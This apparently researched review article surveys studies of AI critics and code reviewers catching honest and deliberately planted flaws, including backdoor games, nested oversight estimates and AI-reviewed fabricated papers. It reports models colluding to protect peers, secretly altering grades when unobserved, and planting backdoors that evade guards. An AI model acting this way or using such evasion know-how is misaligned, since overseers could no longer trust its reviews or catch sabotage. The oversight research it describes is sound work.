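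Invented bugs also cause problems outside experiments. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, permanently closed its reward program for bug reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. Asking more critics may not help. In the paper's own experiments, more than 80 AI agents unanimously endorsed a nonexistent security hole in the encryption software OpenSSL, even though some of them had been assigned to argue against the claim.

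### Can a model tell that somebody has tampered with code?

OpenAI also trained models to detect whether a contractor had tampered with a piece of code, without naming the bug, partly to check that the contractors' edits had no obvious giveaway. Small models did poorly, and performance improved steadily with size. The larger models may have partly learned to recognise a contractor's style of editing, which wouldn't help against a model that writes the whole program itself.

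Written critiques often identified bugs in code that models trained only to give verdicts had misjudged. McAleese and colleagues took the tenth of cases in which the largest verdict-only model was most confidently wrong, and critics still caught the planted bug in about 54% of them. A developer would be unwise to skip the critique just because a verdict-only model had flagged nothing suspicious.

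In another experiment, critiques made no significant difference to how well contractors judged solutions to difficult programming-contest problems. The contractors saw two solutions to a problem, one that passed all the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. The researchers had sampled many solutions from ChatGPT to find pairs that were hard to tell apart, while the critic got a single attempt at each. They suspect that this imbalance in computing explains the result, although they also used an early critic that didn't search through alternative critiques. Nobody had planted these bugs, but a deceptive model might also be able to put much more effort into its work than the critic puts into checking it.

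### Natural and scripted bugs in the same designs

By 2026 critics were catching nearly all the bugs in some tests of short programs. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on 114 hardware designs written in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Each design had a correct version and a buggy one. The critic saw the specification and one version, and had to say whether the code was correct, without running it. Language models had made 97 of the bugs by accident, and engineers had planted the other 17.

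| Critic | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 96.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.1% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.7% | 41.2% |

Eleven of the 12 models caught at least 96% of the buggy designs. GPT-4.1 had a higher detection rate than Claude Haiku 5.5 but also rejected more than half of the correct designs.

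For 42 of the designs, Mahmud also tested critics on a bug made by a script that changed one small thing, such as an operator or the direction of a comparison. Across all 12 models, critics missed 28 of 504 natural bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 scripted ones (1.8%). Mahmud argues that critics missed fewer scripted bugs because a scripted change alters one visible symbol, whereas a natural bug sits in code that a model generated to look right.

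In OpenAI's study, the planted bugs were the harder ones to catch, probably because people planted them rather than a script. A script inserts bugs without information about what reviewers find difficult, while OpenAI's contractors could test their bugs on a critic and look for harder ones. A high detection rate on scripted bugs is therefore weak evidence that a critic would catch bugs planted by a deceptive author.

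Mahmud's natural bugs, however, came from Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of models older than most of the critics, so they don't show how well critics catch bugs written by equally capable models. There were also few misses, and Llama 3.3 70B accounted for 30 of the 59 on the full set of 114 designs. The count depends on correct labels, too. Mahmud removed six further pairs, which had produced half of all the apparent misses, after finding that the supposedly buggy version was logically sound and failed only because of quirks in the simulation.

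Mahmud sampled five verdicts on each design from each of three models, but taking the majority left accuracy level or slightly lower. At least 93% of the designs got the same verdict all five times, so the critics' errors were mostly systematic. This matters for deliberate flaws because an author can only exploit mistakes that a critic makes consistently.

Having the critic write its reasons before its verdict did help. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%, mainly because it rejected fewer correct designs. In 15 cases under the original format, a model gave a verdict and then reasoned to the opposite one. Telling models to trace the code step by step didn't help if the verdict still came first. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, also found that models often reject correct code, and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse.

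Mahmud also checked the explanations. Other models judged that 94% of all correct alarms named the real defect, and a person partly checked their judgments. Llama 3.3 70B did much worse. Of the buggy designs, it flagged 74% but correctly explained the bug in only 41%, so an engineer would not have learned what to fix from nearly half of its correct alarms.

### Bugs that have already passed a test

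Natural bugs that have passed some tests, as sabotaged code would have to, are much harder to catch. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 write short Python functions and kept 110 faulty solutions that passed the tests Haiku had seen but failed a hidden set. A GPT-5.6 model read each solution and decided whether to block it. A single reading blocked 10.7% of the faulty solutions. When the model read each solution eight times and any one objection blocked it, the detection rate rose to 30.0%, with a false-positive rate of 16.0%.

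The tests had removed the easiest bugs, as they would with sabotage. But some of the remaining "bugs" may not have been fair targets, because a critic can't reliably tell that a program breaks a requirement that nobody stated. Critics from three model families had all failed to flag 57 of the 110 solutions, and two AI raters judged that in 44 of these the specification didn't settle what the program should do.

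The results also depended on what counted as raising an alarm. In eight readings, a stronger model from the same company as the author blocked only about 4% of the faulty solutions, but it made some complaint about 59% of them and about 34% of the correct ones. A critic that seems to miss a bug may have noticed something but decided it wasn't serious enough to block.

Dong also tested errors planted outside code. In 49 cases, a scientific report, its results file and the log of the run disagreed. A simple program that traced each number to its source flagged all 49. In another 25, all three contained the same error, and the program flagged none because it only compared records. An AI critic, which can also judge whether a result is plausible, flagged 23 of the 25, 21 of them for a sound reason.

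The AI critic did worse on datasets. It flagged 65 of the 140 that had planted faults, while a program that applied rules from the data's documentation flagged 92. Together they flagged 112. The critic's false-positive rate on clean data was 2.9%. Dong read its complaints about supposedly clean items and found that some described real defects Dong had introduced by accident.

### Code review in everyday use

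OpenAI's current code reviewer descends from CriticGPT. Trębacz and colleagues reported in December 2025 that it comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding model. They also tested how much computing the reviewer needs, using problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. It found a large share of the serious problems even with a small fraction of the computing used to write the code.

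The AI reviewer consistently found more of the known problems in human-written code than in model-written code, and its performance on model-written code fell faster when it had less compute. This may be because a model has trouble spotting the kinds of mistake it makes itself, though the two sets of code may also have differed in other ways. To check whether the model is learning to get around its own reviews, Trębacz and colleagues compare how often its comments on human-written and model-written changes prove useful. They had not yet seen any sign of this, but they say there is no clean way to measure it directly.

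All of these tests depend on somebody's list of known problems. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) found that automated tools covered 20% to 32% of the concerns that human reviewers had raised. The humans scored 100% by construction, because their concerns were the answer key. The tools tended to comment on other matters, and those comments may still have been valid.

The same caution applies to the claim in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* that human reviewers alone catch 50% of bugs, the best AI reviewer 71.9%, and the two combined 82.1%. The human figure is 50% because of how the researchers built the benchmark. The combined figure counts every bug that either the humans or the AI caught, and doesn't account for the fact that people may read less carefully once they have the AI's review. Performance also fell by up to 25.5% when the researchers ran the same reviewer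 on their company's internal code.

### From paid contractors to a deceptive model

Of the people who planted these bugs, OpenAI's contractors were the most like a deceptive author, because they looked for bugs that a critic might miss. But they were people with limited time, and a bug was good enough if the critic missed it at least once in three tries. A model could consider far more candidate bugs and apply a stricter standard. The contractors also worked on existing code, and had no chance to write a misleading summary of it or add a backdoor that only a rare input would trigger.

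CriticGPT also had the advantage of training on a large collection of bugs from the same contractors who planted the test bugs. Nobody would have such a collection from a model that had only just begun to deceive. ChatGPT's results are more informative about that case, because it beat the human reviewers on planted bugs without such training, and contractors had designed many of the bugs to get past it.

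The programs were also short. The answers in OpenAI's training data averaged fewer than 400 tokens (pieces of words), or a few dozen lines of code, and Mahmud's designs ran from 6 to 134 lines. McAleese and colleagues did not test bugs spread over several parts of a program so that no single passage looks wrong. Newer reviewers can search a whole codebase, but a larger codebase also gives an author more places to put a flaw.

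In one respect the contractors had an easier job than a saboteur, because they could plant any bug they thought of. A saboteur needs a bug with a particular effect, such as leaking a password or producing a false research result. That rules out most of the bugs a contractor could have used, and it lets the critic focus on the passages where a flaw would do the most damage. But the contractors' bugs didn't have to pass any tests, and Dong's results suggest that bugs that do pass are much harder to find. The studies don't show which of these effects is larger.

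McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to plant the bugs instead. That would remove the limit on the planter's time, and they expected it to produce subtly wrong code that looked more like a model's usual work.

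## Can a critic find flaws hidden by a model as capable as itself?

Two years before CriticGPT, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained one language model both to answer questions and to criticise answers (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). They expected the model to recognise the same mistakes in either role. The models are now very old, but the study tested them on deliberate flaws as well as honest mistakes, and measured how the balance between author and critic changed as both improved.

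### One model in both roles

The model's main task was to summarise one aspect of a story, encyclopedia entry or news article. In one example, the critique was that a summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom without mentioning that the setting is a video game. The researchers trained the model to imitate sample answers, critiques and revisions written by OpenAI's contractors.

In the main experiment, contractors listed as many flaws as they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could copy, edit or ignore. Some summaries came from the model, some from a contractor trying to write a good one, and some from the same contractor trying to mislead. OpenAI asked for misleading summaries that were clearly wrong but whose flaws would take a reader a long time to find. The contractors who wrote them recorded the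 intended flaw and later checked whether anyone had found it.

Contractors found the intended flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% of the time without them. (Each figure has a standard error of about five percentage points.) The critiques also helped contractors find fault with more of the model's own summaries, 78% compared with 54%. Contractors don't seem to have accepted many bad critiques, because the people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted complaints valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones.

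With the critic's help, people found about two thirds more of the deliberate flaws, but they still missed more than half. These figures don't measure the model's own detection rate, because a contractor could ignore a correct critique or find the flaw without one. The instructions told contractors to read only as much of the source text as they needed, so a careful reader without the critic might have found more than 27%.

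People wrote all the deliberately misleading summaries. The critic also reviewed work written by the same model, but the flaws in that work were unintentional, so the experiment has no case of a model hiding a flaw from a copy of itself.

### Larger authors and larger critics

Saunders and colleagues also compared five models of different ability, each criticising its own summaries. Contractors found something to criticise in more than 85% of the weakest models' summaries, but in less than 70% of the strongest models'. Even among summaries with a known fault, critics had more trouble criticising those from larger models. But larger models were also better critics, and this effect was stronger, so they more often wrote helpful critiques of their own faulty summaries than smaller models did.

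This trend favors the critic, but Saunders and colleagues wrote that they had "no strong reason" to believe it was fundamental. It was less consistent on four artificial tasks, including adding numbers and solving logic puzzles. The training data also contained more critiques of the stronger models' answers, though the researchers thought this had little effect.

They also didn't know whether the trend would hold if both the author and the critic were trained with reinforcement learning. They had trained their models only to imitate people. Training that rewards an author whenever its critic accepts an answer will favor faults that the critic misses, even if nobody intends this.

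### Knowing that something is wrong without saying what

Saunders and colleagues looked for a gap between their models' ability to recognize a bad answer and their ability to explain what is wrong with it. People can have a similar gap. They can usually tell a cat from a dog at a glance, but may struggle to explain why a particular photograph doesn't show a dog.

In one experiment, a model wrote two answers to the same question, and two methods were used to choose between them. The first method kept the answer that the model rated as less likely to contain a flaw. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each answer, a person judged how serious each valid critique was, and the answer with the less serious problem was kept. If the model's probabilities pick better answers than its critiques do, the model has some information about quality that its critiques don't convey.

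On summaries, the probabilities picked better answers than the critiques did, and the gap stayed about the same as the models grew. Among the artificial tasks, the probabilities also did better on logic puzzles, but the critiques did better on addition and a reading test. Saunders and colleagues suspect this was because the critique method used a checker with access to the right answers, which could reject false critiques. They concluded that larger models may still have relevant knowledge that they don't express.

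They found the same gap with deliberate flaws. In a further test, their largest model had to tell a misleading summary from an honest one by the same person. Its yes-or-no judgment of whether a summary contained a flaw was more accurate than a judgment based on its written critiques. Having it write more critiques and use the one it rated most helpful improved accuracy, but the gains seemed to level off short of the yes-or-no judgment's accuracy, possibly in part because the model rated minor complaints as highly as serious ones.

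CriticGPT gives some evidence in the other direction, since its written critiques caught about half of the planted bugs that a verdict-only model had been most confidently wrong about. Both results can hold because verdicts can be more accurate overall while written critiques still catch some flaws that verdicts miss. Saunders and colleagues also suggest that writing a critique might help a model judge an answer, much as working through a problem helps it solve one. If so, the gap may be smaller in newer models that reason at length before giving a verdict.

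When a critic flags work but can't explain why, a person at least knows which work to check. But that person then has to find the flaw with little help, and contractors working without help found only 27% of the deliberate flaws.

### Errors that the author and critic share

A critic also misses flaws because it shares the author's false beliefs. A model that has learned the wrong date for a battle will write that date in an article, and may well accept it when it reviews the article.

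Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' errors overlap. Counting how often two models agree isn't enough, because two accurate models will agree on most questions anyway. So they built on an existing measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

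Here two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Suppose each is right on 80% of questions. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, so they would agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, the measure is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A value of 0 means that their errors overlap no more than chance would predict, and 1 means that they err on exactly the same questions. Goel and colleagues' version also accounts for whether the models choose the same wrong answer and the probability each model assigns to each answer.

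Nine models then judged other models' answers to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose errors were similar to their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model had scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

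Some of this preference is deserved, because a good judge will tend to resemble a good author. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. This suggests that using a critic from a different company isn't enough if its errors are similar to the author's. However, it doesn't prove that similarity causes the higher scores, and they could measure similarity only on multiple-choice questions.

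The overlap also seems to grow with ability. Goel and colleagues grouped 130 models by accuracy, compared each one with models in its group from other developers, and found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same trend and some surprising pairs. For example, two models with no publicly known direct connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the questions in one set and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those.

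These results matter for anyone who hopes to make up for one critic's weaknesses by adding more critics. Suppose three critics each miss 40% of flaws. If their misses are independent, all three will miss 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% of flaws. If they all miss the same flaws, 40% will still get through.

Real critics will probably fall somewhere in between. If 20% of flaws lie in a blind spot common to all three critics, and each critic independently misses a quarter of the rest, then each misses 40% overall. Together they miss 20% + 80% × 0.25³, or about 21%, and adding more critics with the same blind spot cannot bring this below 20%. Adding critics also increases false alarms. If each critic independently flags 10% of sound work, the three together will flag about 27% of it.

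*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right only 75% of the time but made their errors independently, their majority would be right about 98% of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a user without the answer key wouldn't have known which one to believe. A critic that gives reasons may do better than a vote, because the user can check its claim.

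Ignoring uncertain answers may not help much either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, both tended to be confident in it. The sample is small, though, and some of the overlap may be due to chance.

All these measurements concern honest mistakes. A critic that is a copy of the author may be more likely to recognise a deliberate flaw than a mistake that comes from a shared false belief, because an author that plants a flaw knows it is there and the copy has most of the same knowledge. But the critic has to search for the flaw, while the author knows where it is. The author may also know something that the critic can't see, such as the result of an experiment that it left out of a report. And if the author can predict how it would react to the work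 as a reader, it can predict how the critic will react.

### When a model reviews its own work

A model may miss a flaw in something it has just written, even when it can recognise that flaw elsewhere. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate the same actions in different settings. On fixes to real software, ratings had an AUROC of 0.99 when the model saw the code in a new conversation. This fell to 0.92 when it rated the code in the turn after writing it, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in a single response. The drop came mainly from models rating their own incorrect code too highly, and letting them reason more didn't reliably help.

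In another of their tests, models wrote unsafe code because someone had put malicious instructions in the files they were working on. The models were five times as likely to approve this code when they reviewed it as their own earlier work. This bias depended on whether the code appeared in the conversation as the model's own output; merely telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. The bias was strongest when the model really had written the code.

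*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found a similar weakness by placing identical errors either in a model's own answer or in text from outside. Its "blind spot" measures how much worse a model is at correcting the error in its own answer. The blind spot was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, and *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reports an average of 64.5% for 14 open models on the same benchmark. Adding a word such as "But" or "However" to the answer was enough to prompt more corrections, so the models had the ability to correct many of these errors.

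A developer can avoid much of this bias by running the critic in a new conversation, but that doesn't remove the false beliefs that the author and critic share. These results also mean that a test on a fixed set of flawed programs may overstate how well a model will check its own work.

### AI reviewers of unsound AI papers

*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that was trying to deceive its reviewers. GPT-5 wrote papers about AI that reported invented results without running any experiments, and three other OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed each paper. GPT-5 is newer than all three, which probably gave it some advantage, but it knew nothing about the reviewers and got no feedback from them.

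Jiang and colleagues ran the reviewers on 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference that accepted about 32% of its submissions. They set the acceptance threshold at the score where the reviewers would accept roughly the same share. At that threshold, the reviewers accepted 32% to 67% of the invented papers, depending on the instructions GPT-5 had followed, so the invented papers did at least as well as real submissions. At a slightly lower threshold, they accepted 49% to 82%. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) notes that these verdicts came from AI reviewers and that no conference accepted the papers.

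The reviewers noticed more problems than their scores suggest. Between 31% and 52% of the papers drew an integrity concern from at least one reviewer, and nearly all of these concerns came from o3. But o3 still gave an accepting score to between 26% and 52% of the papers it had raised concerns about.

Jiang and colleagues then told the reviewers to look for fabrication and tested them on 50 invented papers and 50 real ICLR submissions, with and without a request for a full review.

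| Reviewer | Task | Invented papers flagged | Real papers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Review and check | 81.6% | 44.9% |
| o3 | Check only | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| o4-mini | Review and check | 0% | 8.0% |
| o4-mini | Check only | 64.0% | 74.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Review and check | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Check only | 24.0% | 12.0% |

The best result came from o3 when it also wrote a full review, but it flagged nearly half of the real papers. If 1 in 100 submissions were invented, fewer than 2% of the papers it flagged would actually be invented. The real papers may have had problems, since nobody had checked that they were sound. Still, o4-mini flagged more of the real papers than of the invented ones when it only had to check for fabrication.

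Asking for the extra check led reviewers to raise concerns about more papers (86%, up from 57%), but they also accepted more papers (44%, up from 28%). Half of the papers were real, so some of the extra acceptances may have been deserved. Even so, the reviewers weren't turning their suspicions into lower scores.

These reviewers had only the papers, so they could not run code or inspect the data, and in this case no real experiments had been run. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* describes an experiment by Luo and colleagues on hidden methodological failures in automated research, some of which the researchers had induced. Audits that used only the manuscript were right 53.7% of the time, little better than guessing on a balanced set. With records of how the work was done, they were right 81.5% of the time.

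Newer models are better at finding specific errors in papers, though the errors in the best recent test were easier targets. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) had models plant 357 errors in 30 real papers on astrophysics and machine learning. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant, and the models had to meet a quota for each type and severity, so they weren't choosing the errors a reviewer would be most likely to miss. Claude Sonnet 4.6 planted the errors in the astrophysics papers. The table shows the share of those errors that three models caught without tools when given either a one-sentence request for a review or detailed instructions.

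| Reviewer | One-sentence request | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% |

All three were leading models from different companies, but when given the short request, one caught five times as many errors as another. General ability is evidently a poor guide to how well a model will work as a critic. The models' ranking might also change with a different subject or type of flaw.

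Tools helped when they gave the reviewer evidence it didn't already have. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 79.1% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers by reading alone, and 91.1% when it could write and run its own checks. Errors in how a paper described other research were the hardest to catch. Skepthical, a reviewing system that Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves, retrieves and reads the cited papers. It caught 46.7% of these errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 26.7%.

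In machine learning, Skepthical lost that advantage, apparently because the other models had already learned more of the literature. Its overall detection rate was 70.6% in astrophysics and 76.7% in machine learning, compared with 81.1% for GPT-5.5 in machine learning. Most of the systems had false-positive rates below 10%. A tool can also expose an error that author and critic share, because the result of a calculation or the content of a cited paper doesn't depend on either model.

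A little evidence comes from outside the laboratory. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) describes a conference for which AI systems wrote papers and three AI models reviewed them. The organisers' checks found two papers containing attempts to manipulate the AI reviewers, and the conference accepted neither. Nobody knows how many other attempts, if any, went undetected. The checks also flagged at least one problematic reference in more than half of the submissions, so a reviewer looking for deception would have had to distinguish it from many ordinary errors.

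The three reviewers' scores had an average correlation of 0.48, so they disagreed a good deal. That is encouraging if the models were noticing different problems, but the correlation doesn't measure how often all three missed the same problem.

### Failing to see a flaw and failing to report it

So far the critic has been trying to find and report flaws. But a critic might also find a flaw and keep quiet about it, especially if it shares the author's aims. A copy of a deceptive author might share all of them.

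Every model tested in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, disobeyed its instructions in some way to protect itself or another model. In some cases, the model deliberately put errors in its answers. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes a critic that sometimes graded other models accurately when it believed people were monitoring it and altered the scores when it believed they weren't. Dawn Song, the computer scientist who led the research, told Fortune that the prompt hadn't mentioned protecting other models.

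The researchers built these situations to see whether the behavior could occur, so the results don't measure how often a critic would protect an author in ordinary code review. They do show that a critic's reports can depend on more than its ability to detect flaws.

A high detection rate on honest mistakes doesn't show that a critic can catch deliberate flaws. Suppose a critic reports 90% of honest mistakes but never reports a deliberate flaw. If 10 out of 1,000 flaws are deliberate, its overall detection rate is 89.1%, too close to 90% for anyone to notice the difference.

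One way to tell whether a critic can't see a flaw or won't report it is to keep the flaw the same and change what the critic knows about the situation. If it never reports the flaw, it probably can't see it, although a critic that always kept quiet would produce the same result. If it reports the flaw in one version but not another, it can see the flaw, and the difference between the versions is a clue to why it didn't always report it.

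Khullar and colleagues ran a test of this kind and found that models recognised bad code in a new conversation after approving it as their own. They think this leniency is unlikely to have the same cause as deliberate collusion between models, partly because fairly weak models show it too. Leniency towards its own work wouldn't explain the behaviour of the critic that Fortune describes, since that critic's scores changed depending on whether it believed people were watching.

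A critic that can't see a flaw may find it with better tools, more time or more training. None of these will help if the critic is unwilling to report what it finds, and neither will adding more copies of it. A developer could use a critic with a different origin, though in the peer-preservation experiments models also protected models other than themselves. Ordinary programs that check calculations or compare a report with its data have no aims to share with the author, but they find only the kinds of flaw they were written to find.

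Developers can also plant flaws in the work a critic normally reviews and count how many it reports. This exposes a critic that is unwilling to report flaws only if the planted flaws look like the work of an author it would protect and the critic can't tell that it is being tested.

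## How does detection change when the author is more capable than the critic?

A developer that doesn't yet trust its newest model may have to check it with an older one that it does trust. The author is then more capable than the critic, which raises the question of how far the critic's detection rate falls. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* by setting language models against each other in four games, in which one model tried to deceive and the other, the guard, tried to catch it. Whether extra ability helped mainly the deceiver or mainly the guard depended on the game.

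### Two ratings for every model

In each game, Engels and colleagues gave every model one rating as a deceiver and another as a guard. If the deceiver's rating is E_H and the guard's is E_G, the guard's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

This is the Elo formula, in which only the difference between the ratings matters. The guard wins half the time when the ratings are equal, 24% of the time when its rating is 200 points lower, and 9% of the time when its rating is 400 points lower.

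Two models of equal general ability can have very different ratings in a game when one plays the guard and the other plays the deceiver. Suppose a model rates 1,200 as a guard and 1,000 as a deceiver. When it plays a copy of itself, the guard wins 76% of the time because this game is easier for guards. In a game that favors deceivers, the guard would usually lose.

For general ability, Engels and colleagues used each model's score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They expected skill at a game to depend on general ability in three stages. Below some level g₁, a model can't really play, and getting slightly more capable doesn't help. Between g₁ and a higher level g₂, its rating in the game rises in a straight line:

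rating = starting rating + slope × (general ability − g₁)

Above g₂, the model already plays as well as the game allows, and the line goes flat again.

The first test used a counting game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 16 can always win, since the opponent must leave the total between 17 and 20. By the same reasoning, 11, 6 and 1 are also winning totals. Models that had worked this out had nothing more to learn, and their ratings levelled off as expected.

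The slopes determine which side gains an advantage when authors and critics improve together. If deceivers gain one point in a game for every point of general ability and guards gain half a point, then when both sides gain 400 points of general ability, the guards fall 200 points relative to the deceivers. Guards that used to win 76% of the time would win 50%, even though the two sides were still equally capable in general. Saunders and colleagues had studied the same question for summaries and found that their critics improved faster than their authors.

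### Planting and spotting backdoors

The game closest to code review was Backdoor Code. Engels and colleagues gave the deceiver a working solution to a competition-level programming problem, one of 225, and asked it to add a backdoor. To win, it had to meet three conditions:

- the altered program still passed the original tests, which the deceiver couldn't see;
- the program gave a wrong answer on an input that the deceiver named;
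- the guard, reading the problem and the program with its comments removed, did not flag it.

The deceiver had up to five attempts to meet the first two conditions, and lost if all five failed. If one succeeded, the guard read the program five times, and its majority verdict decided the game.

Guards began with a clear advantage. Even the strongest deceivers barely exceeded a 50% success rate against the weakest guards. But general ability helped deceivers much more than guards, whose ratings stayed nearly flat as ability increased. If both trends continued, guards would eventually lose their advantage.

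The stronger models succeeded more often because they wrote working backdoors more often, not because they hid them better. Among backdoors that met the first two conditions, guards were no more likely to miss those written by stronger models.

Suppose guards miss half of all working backdoors, whoever wrote them. A weak author that produces a working backdoor for 20% of programs would win 10% of its games, and a stronger author that produces one for 80% would win 40%. The formula would rate the stronger author about 310 points higher, even though guards catch the same share of working backdoors from both. An author whose backdoors always worked would win 50%, and could win more only by learning to hide them better.

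So the deceivers' steep gains probably can't continue for long unless stronger models also get better at concealment. The detection rate on working backdoors is what matters to a developer, and the author's ability made no difference to that rate in this experiment.

The game may also overstate how well the guards detect backdoors. A guard wins by flagging a backdoored program and is not penalized for flagging a clean one, so a guard that flagged everything would win every game. Engels and colleagues report no false-positive rate, so their guards may have rejected sound code as readily as some of Mahmud's critics did.

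The backdoors were also fairly crude. Each was in a single short program and had to get past only automated tests and a model. They were often obvious to a person, though there were exceptions, including one by ChatGPT-4o that only three guards identified. Engels and colleagues based the game on AI control research, which looks for ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. In that research, a weaker trusted model reading a stronger model's code catches some planted backdoors but not all.

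### Games in which guards gained more

In Debate, the guard judged three-round debates between two models. More capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were no better at getting the judge to choose the wrong answer. Engels and colleagues had expected the debaters' ratings to stay flat because debate is adversarial, so if a debater gets better at defending the wrong answer, its opponent can use the same skill to defend the right one.

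A deceiver in Backdoor Code faces no such opponent, so part of the difference between the games may come from the help the judge receives. The debate results are based on only 20 questions from each of four sets, and on one set, more capable judges and debaters did not do much better than less capable ones.

Mafia is a party game in which one player is secretly a killer and the others, the villagers, try to work out who it is. The killer removes a player each night, and everybody discusses and votes during the day. In games with one killer and five villagers, more capable models did better in both roles, but extra ability helped villagers more than killers.

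The Mafia result looks more encouraging than earlier work on similar games. *Hoodwinked* (2023) found that the more advanced model was the more effective killer in 18 of 24 comparisons. *WOLF* (2025) describes several studies in which models lied convincingly but were poor at noticing others' lies. These findings are compatible with the Mafia result, since models can be bad at detection and still be improving at it faster than at lying. *Hoodwinked* also found that discussion helped the innocent players, who banished the killer in 55% of games with discussion and 33% without.

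In the fourth game, Wargames, one AI role-played trying to escape from a fictional company while another tried to contain it. A third model narrated events and decided who had won. Models with more general ability were better at containment but mostly no better at escaping, perhaps because models of every level came up with similar escape plans. Engels and colleagues point out that role-playing an escape is very different from carrying one out.

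### Checking a much stronger model in stages

If a critic is too weak to check an author directly, a developer could try working up to it through a series of models. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which, if it passes, becomes the trusted model and checks the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. They count it as a success only if the trusted model wins at every stage, so they multiply the chances of winning each stage to get the overall chance of success.

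Whether the extra stages help depends on which side has the advantage when guard and deceiver are equally capable. Suppose that both gain one rating point per point of general ability, and that a guard starts 400 points ahead of an equally capable deceiver. If the guard checks a model 400 points more capable, the two have equal ratings, and the guard wins 50% of the time. With one model in between, each guard is rated 200 points above the deceiver it faces. Each wins 76% of the time, and both win 58% of the time. A third stage would lower the total slightly, to 56%, because one more guard would have to win.

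If the guard starts with no advantage, a single check across the whole gap succeeds 9% of the time. With two stages that each succeed 24% of the time, both succeed only about 6% of the time, so adding a stage lowers the success rate.

Engels and colleagues used the slopes from their experiments to estimate the best achievable success rate when the strongest model is 400 points more capable than the first guard. On Chatbot Arena, a gap of that size means people prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time.

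| Game | Deceivers, as ability rises | Guards, as ability rises | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Flat | Improve | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Improve | Improve faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Improve steeply | Nearly flat | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Mostly flat | Improve | 9.4% |

Debate's much higher figure isn't directly comparable with the others, because a judge who flips a coin is right 50% of the time, while a player acting at random in the other games would almost never win. Wargames has the lowest estimate even though its guards improved and its deceivers mostly didn't. The fitted lines imply that its deceivers started far ahead of equally capable guards, so a favorable slope doesn't guarantee a high estimate.

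These estimates go well beyond the measurements. The most capable of the 14 models, a version of GPT-4o, scored 1,377 on Chatbot Arena and the least capable, Llama 3.2 3B, scored 1,103, so the largest gap between any two models was 274 points. To estimate results at a 400-point gap, Engels and colleagues extended the fitted lines and assumed that they never level off. In Backdoor Code, this means assuming that deceivers keep gaining from writing working backdoors more often, even though the share that work can't exceed 100%. The 10.0% may therefore be too pessimistic.

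Other assumptions favor the guards. The estimates treat the stages as independent, although one model's undetected sabotage could affect how it checks the next model. They use the best number of stages, which a developer wouldn't know in advance. They also treat a model that loses one game as fully trusted at the next stage, but a real model that behaved well under one check might still behave badly later.

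### Weak judges with strong debaters

Researchers had already tested whether a weak judge could learn the truth from stronger models. They usually compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge can question it. Consultancy resembles a person asking a model to explain its own work.

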